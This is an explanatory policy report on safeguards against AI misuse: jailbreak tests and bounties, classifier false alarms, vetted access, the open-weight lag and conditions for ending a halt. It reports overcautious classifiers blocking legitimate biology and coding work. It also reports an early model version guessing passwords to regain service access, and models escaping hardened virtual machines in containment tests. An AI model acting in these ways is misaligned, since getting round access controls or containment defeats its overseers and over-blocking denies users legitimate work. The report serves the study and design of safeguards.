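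In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra's refusal rate was 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 59%. The gap probably overstates Astra's advantage because, according to Astra's system card, OpenAI built its fixed sets of jailbreak prompts to get past earlier models.

Those fixed sets partly test new attacks, because half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This is better evidence than a test on familiar attacks alone, but OpenAI still chose the attacker, and a criminal may think of something quite different.

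A rate per request also says little about someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With a refusal rate of 91.5%, $p$ is 0.085, so the chance of at least one success is about 59% after 10 attempts and 99% after 50. This assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't, and OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that customers face. The calculation still shows why a refusal rate that sounds high can be weak protection. OpenAI's tests with adaptive attackers use a stricter measure, under which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in the attacker's budget.

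The figure of over 99% for Fable 5's revised classifier is narrower still, because Anthropic trained the classifier specifically to block the technique in Amazon's report. The figure shows that the repair worked, but not how well the classifier would block a technique that nobody has reported.

A more useful measure is how much work it takes to find a new jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties to people who could get Anthropic's protected models to answer eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

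| Safeguard | High-risk attacks found | Queries submitted | Queries per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate classifiers for prompt and answer** | 13 | 695,000 | 53,000 |
| **One classifier that reads both** | 2 | 226,000 | 113,000 |
| **Two classifiers in sequence, before the probe** | 5 | 569,000 | 114,000 |

The newer designs look about twice as hard to break, though counts of two and five are too small for a precise comparison. None of the bounty hunters found a universal jailbreak (one that worked on all eight questions) for the third system. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some, after substantial effort and with automated tools, so a bounty can miss jailbreaks that exist. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the finished system, with the probe, in more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

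Tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards followed a similar pattern. A private bounty drew 2,000 submissions and no jailbreaks, but outside firms found a handful, SC Media reported. One of them, Trajectory Labs, took five days to get Opus 4.8, running with Fable 5's safeguards, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It later spent about 100 hours on Opus 5 and completed one of the test tasks, using prompts written for that task. Anthropic doesn't expect those prompts to work widely.

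A successful jailbreak may also give the attacker a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues tried two kinds of jailbreak on harmless graduate-level science questions, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The gap between the two scores worried the researchers, because it suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce the model's performance less.

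Jailbreaks differ so much that an assessor learns little from counting them. Anthropic's draft severity scale runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores 0 if it gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, whatever its other features. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but one that does so today scores 0 because every scanner can detect it.

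### What legitimate users lose

Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 sort cyber requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment at launch |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited** | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| **High-risk dual use** | Penetration testing, exploit writing, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
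| **Low-risk dual use** | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| **Benign** | Debugging, secure coding, analysing malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic placed most of its safety margin in the third group, where it knowingly blocks requests that are probably harmless to catch more of the harmful ones near the boundary. This is why Fable 5 interrupts users much more often than the 0.05% in Cunningham and colleagues' trial would suggest. The classifier in that trial covered a narrower subject and had a tighter boundary.

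The best public figures on how often classifiers interrupt programming work come from FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard science and engineering tasks. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 system card that its classifiers flagged 42% of Fable 5's API calls, affecting 26% of its attempts. They flagged 5% of Opus 5's calls, affecting 4% of its attempts. Opus 4.8 took over the flagged work, which may help explain why Fable 5 scored 33.7% and Opus 5 scored 44.4%, although the two are close on many other coding tests. GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered its own classifiers on these tasks.

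Everyday coding is less likely than these tasks to trigger the classifiers, so the 42% figure isn't an estimate of what an ordinary programmer would experience. Anthropic has published only relative figures for everyday coding. It expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. It promised users of its coding tool about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, partly because the new model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more readily than Opus 5's.

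Anthropic at first blocked almost everything in biology. The August revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing, and it mainly helps people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. Anthropic says the remaining blocks leave Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

These researchers' work overlaps with hazardous uses. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. The research behind the blood-pressure drug captopril involved isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A classifier that reads only the request often can't tell a vaccine developer from someone pretending to be one.

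Anthropic measured the fall in false alarms but gave no matching figure for dangerous requests. It said only that it had verified the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. An assessor would need both figures, because a developer can remove any number of false alarms by making the classifier block less.

### Vetted access

Vetted access is meant for legitimate users whom the classifiers can't distinguish from attackers. Anthropic runs two programmes for them. The Cyber Verification Program offers defenders a version of Opus 5 that allows vulnerability research and bug bounty hunting, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Enterprise customers can apply separately to use it for penetration testing. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos 5.1 for research and development, with its other safeguards on.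 Anthropic and the US government enrolled the first participants together. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only a set of American organisations could use it.

OpenAI updated its Trusted Access for Cyber programme for Astra, and it offers defenders the model's advanced cyber capabilities through Daybreak Blue. The results it published for Astra on recent browser flaws reflect the access a Daybreak Blue user gets, so approval makes a very large difference to what a user can do with the model. OpenAI did not say in that announcement how it decides who qualifies or what records it keeps of their work.

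OpenAI also tightens access for accounts it assesses as higher risk. Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from these accounts, and the monitoring systems review more of their history. The longer history helps against someone who spreads a project over many conversations, each harmless by itself.

For biology, OpenAI combines refusals, blocks and bans to slow an attacker down. It expects that an attacker would need tailored help with many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one of these measures. If an attacker needs 50 harmful answers and each one carries an independent 5% chance of detection, the chance of getting all 50 unnoticed is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. Repeated attempts help an attacker find a jailbreak, but they also give the developer more chances to notice and close the account.

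The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, where one working exploit may be all an attacker needs. It also depends on the developer being able to link attempts by the same attacker. OpenAI's threat model includes users who split a project among several accounts and tools. Anthropic says that companies trying to copy its models have used thousands of fake accounts, so attackers can obtain accounts in large numbers.

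Connecting the attempts requires records, which customers often don't want the developer to keep. Everyone who used Fable 5 had to let Anthropic store prompts and answers for 30 days. After complaints, Anthropic designed a system in which business customers store the data on their own cloud servers and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Customers' reviews of their own use should work well if a single employee is responsible for the misuse, but much less well if the people running the company are involved.

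Vetting also can't guarantee what an approved person will do later. OpenAI lists stolen accounts and work outside the approved scope among the risks from its trusted users. Trusted accounts are especially valuable to an attacker because they have fewer safeguards, so they arguably need closer monitoring than ordinary ones.

### Permitting only certain uses

The safeguards described so far block requests that match a list of hazards and allow all others. A developer could instead allow only a list of approved uses. This would block new kinds of attack that a list of hazards misses because nobody foresaw them, but it would also block new kinds of harmless work.

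A list of permitted uses would exclude much of what makes a model with millions of users useful. Such a list suits a single customer or product better. For example, Claude Security uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs for a person to review. The customer gets some of the stronger model's benefit through a product with one purpose.

Suppose a developer under a halt gets permission to license its general model to a hospital group, but only for medical records. The model may summarise patients' histories, draft discharge letters and assign billing codes. A classifier checks that each request concerns one of these tasks. There are still several ways to use the model for other tasks.

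Some hazardous knowledge falls within the permitted domain. Hospitals treat poisonings and dangerous infections, so a doctor may have good reason to ask how a toxin affected a patient. The developer would still need a list of hazards within medicine, which would cause the same false alarms as before.

A user could also disguise unrelated work as a medical record, for example by putting a programming task in the notes of an invented patient. To catch this, the classifier has to check not only whether the request looks medical but also what the answer would be useful for.

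Agents create a harder problem, because they can leave the domain while doing a permitted job. If an import of records fails, an agent may read the error messages, write some code and try again. It is then programming on a hospital network, although its only task was to import records. If a security control caused the failure, the agent may look for a way round it. During Anthropic's internal use of Opus 5, an early version that had been accidentally logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic found attempts to get round restrictions or reach services illegitimately in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, or fewer than 100 per million.

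Instructions can also come from outside the hospital, which receives referral letters and scanned forms from many senders. Any of these documents could contain text written to redirect the agent, an attack called prompt injection. Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in OpenAI's automated tests. At that rate, someone who sent 1,000 hostile documents could expect about two to succeed.

The most dependable way to limit the hospital's model is to restrict its tools. The developer could give it read-only access to one patient's record at a time, block it from using the internet or running code, and have it return answers in a fixed form. The model could then do little damage even if a harmful request got past the classifier, although a person could still copy a harmful answer out of a draft letter. With these limits, the hospital would lose the agent that repairs failed imports. An assessor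 can check such limits much more easily than a classifier's decisions.

### What restriction depends on

All of these controls depend on the weights staying secret. A thief could run the model without the classifiers or account checks and fine-tune away its refusals. Anthropic therefore paired a standard for resisting misuse by customers with one for security when it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025. It lists protection against theft of the weights among the measures that make Opus 5's chemical and biological capabilities acceptable. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra and limits who can access them.

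Besides the model they release, developers keep "helpful-only" versions, which have no safeguards and are used to measure capability. These are also worth stealing, so a security standard that covered only the released model would leave out the most dangerous copies.

Someone can also copy part of a model's capability without access to its weights, by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. Axios reported that Fable 5's classifiers screen for this kind of copying as well as for cyber, biology and chemistry requests. The classifiers should keep exploits out of the collected answers, but a model that learned programming from those answers might then need relatively little extra training to write exploits.

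A developer can let customers fine-tune a private copy of a model without giving them the weights, but fine-tuning can undo the model's refusals. Screening the training data for hazardous material is not enough, because Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous knowledge in an unlearned model by fine-tuning it on only ten unrelated examples. A separate classifier would still run after fine-tuning, but a probe might become less accurate because fine-tuning changes the activations it reads. The developer should at least repeat its jailbreak tests on each customer's version, or refuse to fine-tune its most hazardous models.

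Finally, the developer needs staff to review alerts, investigate reported jailbreaks and retrain the classifiers for as long as the model is available. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised round-the-clock teams to deal with jailbreak reports. A developer that ran short of money could cut these staff without visibly changing the product.

Commercial pressure can also weaken the controls gradually. Anthropic's first classifiers for weapons added 23% to the cost of running a model, and false alarms drive customers towards competitors with looser rules. Since launching Fable 5, Anthropic has narrowed its biology classifier, allowed vulnerability discovery in Fable 5.1 and offered some customers a way to avoid data retention. Each change may have been justified, but an assessor who approved Fable 5's safeguards in June would not have tested the ones that Fable 5.1's customers got.

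## Open weights and developers outside the agreement

Once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer restrict access to its hazardous capabilities, so removing those capabilities beforehand is the only safeguard. Even if removal works perfectly, an attacker may be able to download another developer's model with the same capability a few months later.

### What publication changes

Trained refusals offer little protection once a model's weights are published. They remain in the weights, so a downloaded model may still refuse a harmful request at first, but users can fine-tune it to comply. In an April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, Yong and colleagues spent about $500 on fine-tuning and cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5%.

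Attackers often need to spend little or nothing to get an open-weight model to help them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks and that testers got past the refusals by trying again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it.

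Publication is also permanent, because attackers can keep the old version of an open model even after its developer publishes a safer one. If Fable 5's weights had been public in June, Anthropic could not have switched the model off, and its new classifier would have worked only where people chose to run it.

An assessor can approve a hosted model provisionally and change the terms when someone finds a problem. Approval to publish a model's weights has to hold for everything people might later do with them, including fine-tuning them with data and methods that don't exist yet. OpenAI tried to estimate this in advance by maliciously fine-tuning gpt-oss, but it could only use the methods available in 2025.

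The danger from an old cyber model fades somewhat as defenders fix the flaws it can find. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen doesn't go out of date in the same way, so a biology model released by mistake would probably stay dangerous for longer.

### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI estimates the lag by testing an open model, finding a closed model that performs about as well, and counting the months between their releases. In July it used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and web exploitation, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest usually require more than ten years of it. In the second kind, models attacked simulated networks. These tests included the 32-step corporate attack on which AISI later tested Kimi K3, and which AISI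 thinks would take an expert about 20 hours.

The July estimate of four to seven months was down from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. Two later estimates are close to the July one. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of cyber ability from the research organisation Epoch AI, and in December AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5.

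| Estimate | Open model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AISI, July, short tasks** | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| **AISI, July, short tasks** | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| **AISI, July, corporate network** | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| **Barry, October, cyber index** | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
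| **AISI, December, new networks** | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 5 months, from launch to published weights |

These figures are all imprecise. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results, because it has few networks and a model can get stuck because of poor planning as well as poor hacking. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some scores on the index come from only a few tests.

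The lag is shorter for general ability. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks the models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score. By 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The lag drops suddenly when someone publishes a strong open model and then grows until the next one, so any single figure depends on when it was measured.

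These comparisons also start from a closed model's release. Its developer may have had it, or something stronger, in private for months before that.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July, just before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code and measures how far the model gets towards a complete exploit for each one.

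K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading US models averaged 76.2%. The last stage of the test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading US models reached this stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, but K3 never reached it.

K3 looked more dangerous on the simulated corporate network. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and got about halfway on average, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times in ten. This network is easier to attack than a hardened browser because it has no active defenders and its designers left a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

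An average score can understate this risk. If K3 succeeded against one in ten such businesses, a criminal who tried it on 100 could expect about ten successes. The cost of running the model would hardly deter them. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on the network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The testers had switched off the outside safeguards on the US models, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what a customer could get from them. An attacker using the US models would have to deal with those safeguards, which narrows the practical difference between K3 and its rivals.

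The assessment also went out of date within months, when Moonshot published the much stronger K3.1 Pro, because a reassuring result for one open model is weak evidence about the next.

### How much time removal gains

Suppose developer A has a model with a hazardous capability and agrees to remove it. Developers B, C and D have agreed to nothing, and they would publish open models with the same capability in 5, 8 and 14 months. Attackers can download the capability in month

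$$T = \min_{i \in U} t_i$$

where $U$ is the set of developers who publish without removing it, and $t_i$ is the month in which developer $i$ does so. In other words, only the earliest unrestricted release counts.

| Who removes the capability | When attackers can download it |
|---|---|
| **Nobody, and A publishes now** | Immediately |
| **A** | Month 5 |
| **A and C** | Month 5 |
| **A and B** | Month 8 |
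| **A, B and C** | Month 14 |
| **All four** | When someone reverses the removal, steals an untreated copy or trains a new model |

Developer A's removal of hazardous capabilities delays their spread by five months, however well A does it. Developer C joining the agreement doesn't lengthen the delay while developer B stays outside, and the longest delays come only when nearly every developer has joined. This makes it hard to persuade the first few developers to join, because they give up something useful and get little extra safety in return.

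For cyber capabilities, AISI's figure of four to seven months is a fair estimate of how much time one leading developer can gain by acting alone. The five-month gap between Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro falls within that range.

A developer that is behind the leaders gains less from filtering. DeepSeek's open model outscored the filtered K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, so the filter denied attackers only the few points by which an unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's model.

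The effect of an agreement also depends on which developers sign it. On Raschka's measure of general ability, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind K3.1 Pro. If hacking ability followed the same pattern, a rule for American developers alone would hardly change when attackers get a capability. A rule for Chinese developers alone would delay attackers by about three months, until an American company released an equally capable open model.

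If every developer joins, the delay depends on how durable the removal is. Filtering has worked fairly well against biological knowledge, so a shared rule might keep some of that knowledge out of open models for much longer than a few months. The rule would do less to limit cyber capabilities. Moonshot's filter left K3.1 Pro with most of its cyber skill, so attackers would still get capable models even if every other developer used the same filter.

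The rule would also need a fixed limit. If every open developer promised only not to extend the frontier, as Moonshot did, open models could keep improving a few months behind the closed ones.

Removing a hazardous capability can take so long that it no longer delays attackers. If a halted developer spends six months training a filtered replacement and an unrestricted open model gains the same capability in five, attackers have it before the replacement is ready. Filtering could still be worthwhile for abilities that the open model lacks.

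AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, by using the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equivalent. This only works if the fixes reach users. Software makers often publish a fix's source code before they release the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested whether an open model could take advantage of this delay. GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases that didn't yet include the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

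A few months probably help less in biology, because the nearest equivalents to a software update, such as a new vaccine or better screening of DNA orders, take longer to develop and distribute.

### Copying a restricted model's answers

A rival can shorten the lag by distillation, which means training its own model on a restricted model's best answers. It can then publish the new model without the classifiers used with the original.

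Removal should keep exploits out of those answers more reliably than classifiers do, because the model contains no working exploits to reveal. But neither method restricts ordinary programming ability.

Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips under US export controls. The joint assessment of K3 can't settle either allegation because it measured the model's abilities, not how Moonshot trained it.

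The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why K3 did well on general tests and badly at writing exploits. Anthropic's classifiers would have blocked the most advanced cyber answers, so training data made from Claude's answers would have contained plenty of programming and few exploits. This is plausible, but K3's scores would look much the same if Moonshot had done less cyber training.

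The dates also leave little time for Fable 5 to have played a large part. The public could use it for about two and a half weeks between its launch on 9 June and K3's on 16 July. A developer working fast could fine-tune a nearly finished model on Fable 5's answers in that time.

Even if the explanation is right, blocking the cyber answers did not hold Moonshot back for long, given how well K3.1 Pro did a few months later. A developer under a halt could easily overlook the risk of distillation when it restarts. Once customers can use the model again, rivals posing as customers can resume collecting its answers, including the harmless ones that make their own models more capable.

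### The case for open release

AISI warns of a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models with dangerous capabilities, but it also lists benefits. An organisation can run an open model without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it not to change or disappear, an assurance that Fable 5's customers did not have in June.

Research on safeguards also depends on open weights. Łucki and colleagues could expose the weakness of unlearning because anyone can download and fine-tune Zephyr-7B. If all models were closed, outsiders would need a developer's permission to test whether its removal of hazardous capabilities worked.

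Mozilla makes a broader argument about who controls the technology. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. He compares the present with the early web, when one company tried to control access to it. Supporters of open models worry about cases like the approved list for Mythos 5, where one US official could decide which organisations had a powerful tool.

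Supporters say that open models help security defenders at least as much as they help attackers. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention, according to AsiaOne. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July. A defender may not have time during an attack to apply for vetted access to a closed model.

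Some supporters also think critics have exaggerated the danger. In early autumn the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model Anthropic announced in April, had been open from the start. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached similar cyber ability and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release.

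Serious vulnerabilities in widely used software were then disclosed in a wave that security workers called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the industry has to change how it works with software. He also points out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. An attacker with Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

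A quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence that the release was safe, because the weights will stay available permanently and the model scored slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. The disclosures don't prove that it was harmful either. Many came with fixes, and it isn't clear how much of the work involved open models.

The two sides have less to disagree about where removal works well. A Māori speech model or a cassava app can work without knowledge of how to make a pathogen, so a developer could filter out that knowledge and still publish a useful model. In cybersecurity, a developer still has to choose between publishing a capable tool and keeping it on its own servers.

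### China's draft export controls

Any rule meant to delay attackers for longer than the current lag would have to cover Chinese developers, because Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have published several of the most capable open models. China's government has started to treat AI hacking tools as a risk, but it has not required developers to remove hacking capabilities from their models.

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries published a draft revision of the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for discovering vulnerabilities, AsiaOne reported. It cites the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

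The hacking tools are a small part of the proposed export controls. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 40 additions, 23 of which concern AI. China would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. The revision is part of the commerce ministry's routine management of technology trade and isn't aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

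The effect on open models would depend on whether a general model counts as one of these technologies and whether publishing its weights online counts as exporting it. If officials read both terms broadly, Moonshot might need permission to publish a model that is good at finding flaws. If they read them narrowly, the controls would cover specialised hacking tools but not general models, even those that can do the same work.

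The draft, like the American order of June, controls who receives a technology. It could keep a Chinese model's weights from foreigners without changing what the model can do for users in China.

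## Writing and enforcing the resumption condition

Removing or restricting a capability helps a halted developer only if it counts toward resumption under the terms of the halt. Proposals for pausing AI differ on whether it should count, mainly because they are meant to prevent different things.

### When a halt should end

Under the scheme in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer stops work on any model that fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models. The first developer then isolates its model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls, such as limits on who can use it. Work restarts once the model reaches a safety threshold.

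Alaga and Schuett suggest making the threshold for resuming a model stricter than the one that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests. That seems wise, because a developer that has spent weeks fixing a known failure will probably do better on the test it failed, even if the model is no safer. They don't say where either threshold should be, and they expect whoever makes the decision to need some discretion.

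PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a much more demanding condition. It would allow training of general models more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety is guaranteed (PauseAI, 2024). Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* suggests resuming when "building provably safe AI becomes possible", and only with broad technical and democratic agreement. Narrow systems, such as image classifiers for medical diagnosis, could continue throughout the pause.

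A partial restart fits Alaga and Schuett's scheme because a particular capability caused the halt, and a developer that removes or restricts it has dealt with the cause. A partial restart doesn't satisfy PauseAI, because nobody can prove that a capability is gone from a large model, let alone that the rest of the model is safe. PauseAI also counts strategic planning and writing code as dangerous capabilities, and a general model without them would be much less useful.

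A developer also could not avoid PauseAI's rule by calling a filtered model narrow. The group avoids defining "narrow" because a powerful narrow model might develop general abilities. Instead, it would pause large models that have more than $10^{12}$ weights, use more than $10^{25}$ operations in training, or are likely to outperform GPT-4. Kimi K3.1 Pro exceeds the first limit, with about $3 \times 10^{12}$ weights, and filtering its training data did not reduce that number.

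PauseAI leaves some room for exceptions. An international agency would approve training runs and deployments separately, and it could allow some runs so that researchers can learn from larger systems. A model could be deployed only if it had no dangerous capabilities. A developer could try to meet that requirement by removing such capabilities, but not by restricting them.

The wording of an exit condition matters because halts can be hard to end. In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, recounted in *Pause For Thought*, Nora Belrose predicted that lifting a pause would become a political fight with little connection to safety research, and Matthew Barnett warned that supposedly temporary bans on other technologies had become permanent. PauseAI recognises this danger and responds that it has stated its exit condition clearly. The condition is clear, but no assessor could test a model against it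 today.

A list of named capabilities and tests is less ambitious, but an assessor can finish checking it. It suits a halt imposed over a specific kind of misuse. If a government halted training because it feared losing control of general models, removing virology knowledge would hardly address that fear.

### What to put in the condition

The table gives an example of a condition for a model halted over biology. All its figures are invented.

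| Clause | Example |
|---|---|
| **Capability** | Helping someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a known biological weapon, as defined in a dated document |
| **Comparison model** | A named open model that was public on the day of the halt; the applicant's model may score at most 5 points more on the same test |
| **Attacker's budget** | $50,000 for computing and data, plus two specialists for four weeks |
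| **Burden of proof** | On the applicant; an unclear result counts as a failure |
| **Permissions** | Separate decisions on training, internal use, hosted release and open weights |
| **Retesting** | After any change to the weights, tools or safeguards, and every three months |
| **Withdrawal** | If someone exceeds the limit within the budget, if the weights leak, or if the applicant hides a change |

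The comparison model has to stay fixed, or the limit would rise whenever someone published a stronger open model. The assessor also needs an untreated copy of the applicant's model for comparison.

A fixed dollar budget for an attack buys more computing power as prices fall. PauseAI notes that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, $50,000 would buy four times as much after five years. This is realistic, since real attackers benefit from falling prices too, but the assessor has to recalculate what the budget buys at each retest instead of repeating the old attack.

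The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. In August OpenAI tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. If the same rule applied to a restart, the halt would continue while such doubt remained. But no applicant can rule out every possible attack, so the condition should require it to rule out only attacks within the stated budget. The assessor should also have a deadline, or it could prolong the halt by never finishing.

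Even within the budget, a run of failed attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the assessor makes $n$ independent attempts of the same kind and all of them fail. The highest success rate $p$ that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 20 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attacks, all of them failures, and even then the result covers only attacks like the ones tried. The condition should therefore state how many attempts the assessor will make and how much remaining risk is acceptable.

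Separate permissions for research, internal use and customer use reflect the different ways people and models can cause harm at each stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated environments for research; alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use; and protection against misuse and misalignment for models that customers use.

Internal use is not automatically safer than public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise inside the company, long before release. A model could be safe enough to answer customers' questions through a service with safeguards, but not to run unattended on the developer's own systems.

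Training also needs its own tests. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. The assessor can also let some work within each permission restart before the rest. In August, OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research when it moved Astra work into more secure environments.

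The model has to be retested when the tools and services around it change, as well as when its weights do. A new search tool or a fine-tuning service could restore much of the hazardous capability even if the developer leaves the model unchanged. Repeating every attack after each small update would be wasteful, so a short check could be enough for a revised classifier, with the full set of attacks used for new weights or tools. Regular retests are still necessary when nothing has changed, because attackers' methods improve.

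Grounds for withdrawal should be specific enough for a developer to plan around. When the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5, it kept the right to restore them if circumstances changed, a condition that could cover almost any change. The response should also be proportionate to the problem. A new jailbreak might justify suspending the hosted service while training continues. Open weights cannot be withdrawn once published, so the applicant should have to pass by a wider margin before publishing them.

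### A worked decision

Suppose a developer filters hazardous biology out of its training data, trains a replacement model and applies to restart under the condition in the table. The assessor gives three models the same private, open-ended tasks. These scores are invented too:

| Test | Untreated model | Filtered model | Comparison model | Highest permitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct questions** | 80 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
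| **After fine-tuning within the budget** | 82 | 55 | 45 | 50 |
| **With documents and search** | 86 | 70 | 52 | 57 |

Filtering lowered the score on direct questions by 50 points, and fine-tuning restored 25 of them. The share of the lost capability that the attacker recovered is

$$\frac{55-30}{80-30} = 50\%$$

The filtered model passes the direct test and fails the other two. These results don't decide the application, because each permission gives different people access to the model.

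Training can restart because no customer can use the model during training and the low direct score shows that the filter has helped. The developer must keep filtering new training data, test saved copies of the model at agreed intervals, and stop if the direct score rises above 45. The developer must also meet separate containment rules, because a biology test doesn't measure whether a model will try to break out of its training environment.

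**Internal use can restart for named staff**, because the developer knows who they are and can record what they do. But the model's score when given documents shows that an employee who supplies good ones could still get substantial help, so the classifiers stay on and only the testing team may fine-tune the model on biology. The weights need strong protection, since someone who stole them and spent $50,000 could recover half of what the filter removed.

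**Hosted release can restart once a classifier passes its own test.** Customers can't fine-tune the model unless the developer sells that service, so the fine-tuning result matters less here. But they can attach documents, and the model scores too high with them. The classifier has to inspect both the documents and the answers, and keep a well-equipped attacker's score below 57. Removal still helps if the classifier fails, because a user who gets past it without the right documents has a model that scores 30 instead of 80.

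**The developer may not publish the weights.** Anyone who downloaded them could fine-tune the model past the limit, give it documents and run it without the classifier. Doing all three at once would probably raise the score further, and nobody could recall the copies.

The developer could reasonably object that the document test is unfair because it partly measures general ability. A model with strong general reasoning will do well with good documents however thoroughly the developer filtered its training data. Whoever writes the condition should decide beforehand whether performance that depends on supplied documents counts. The objection wouldn't change the decision here, because the model also failed the fine-tuning test.

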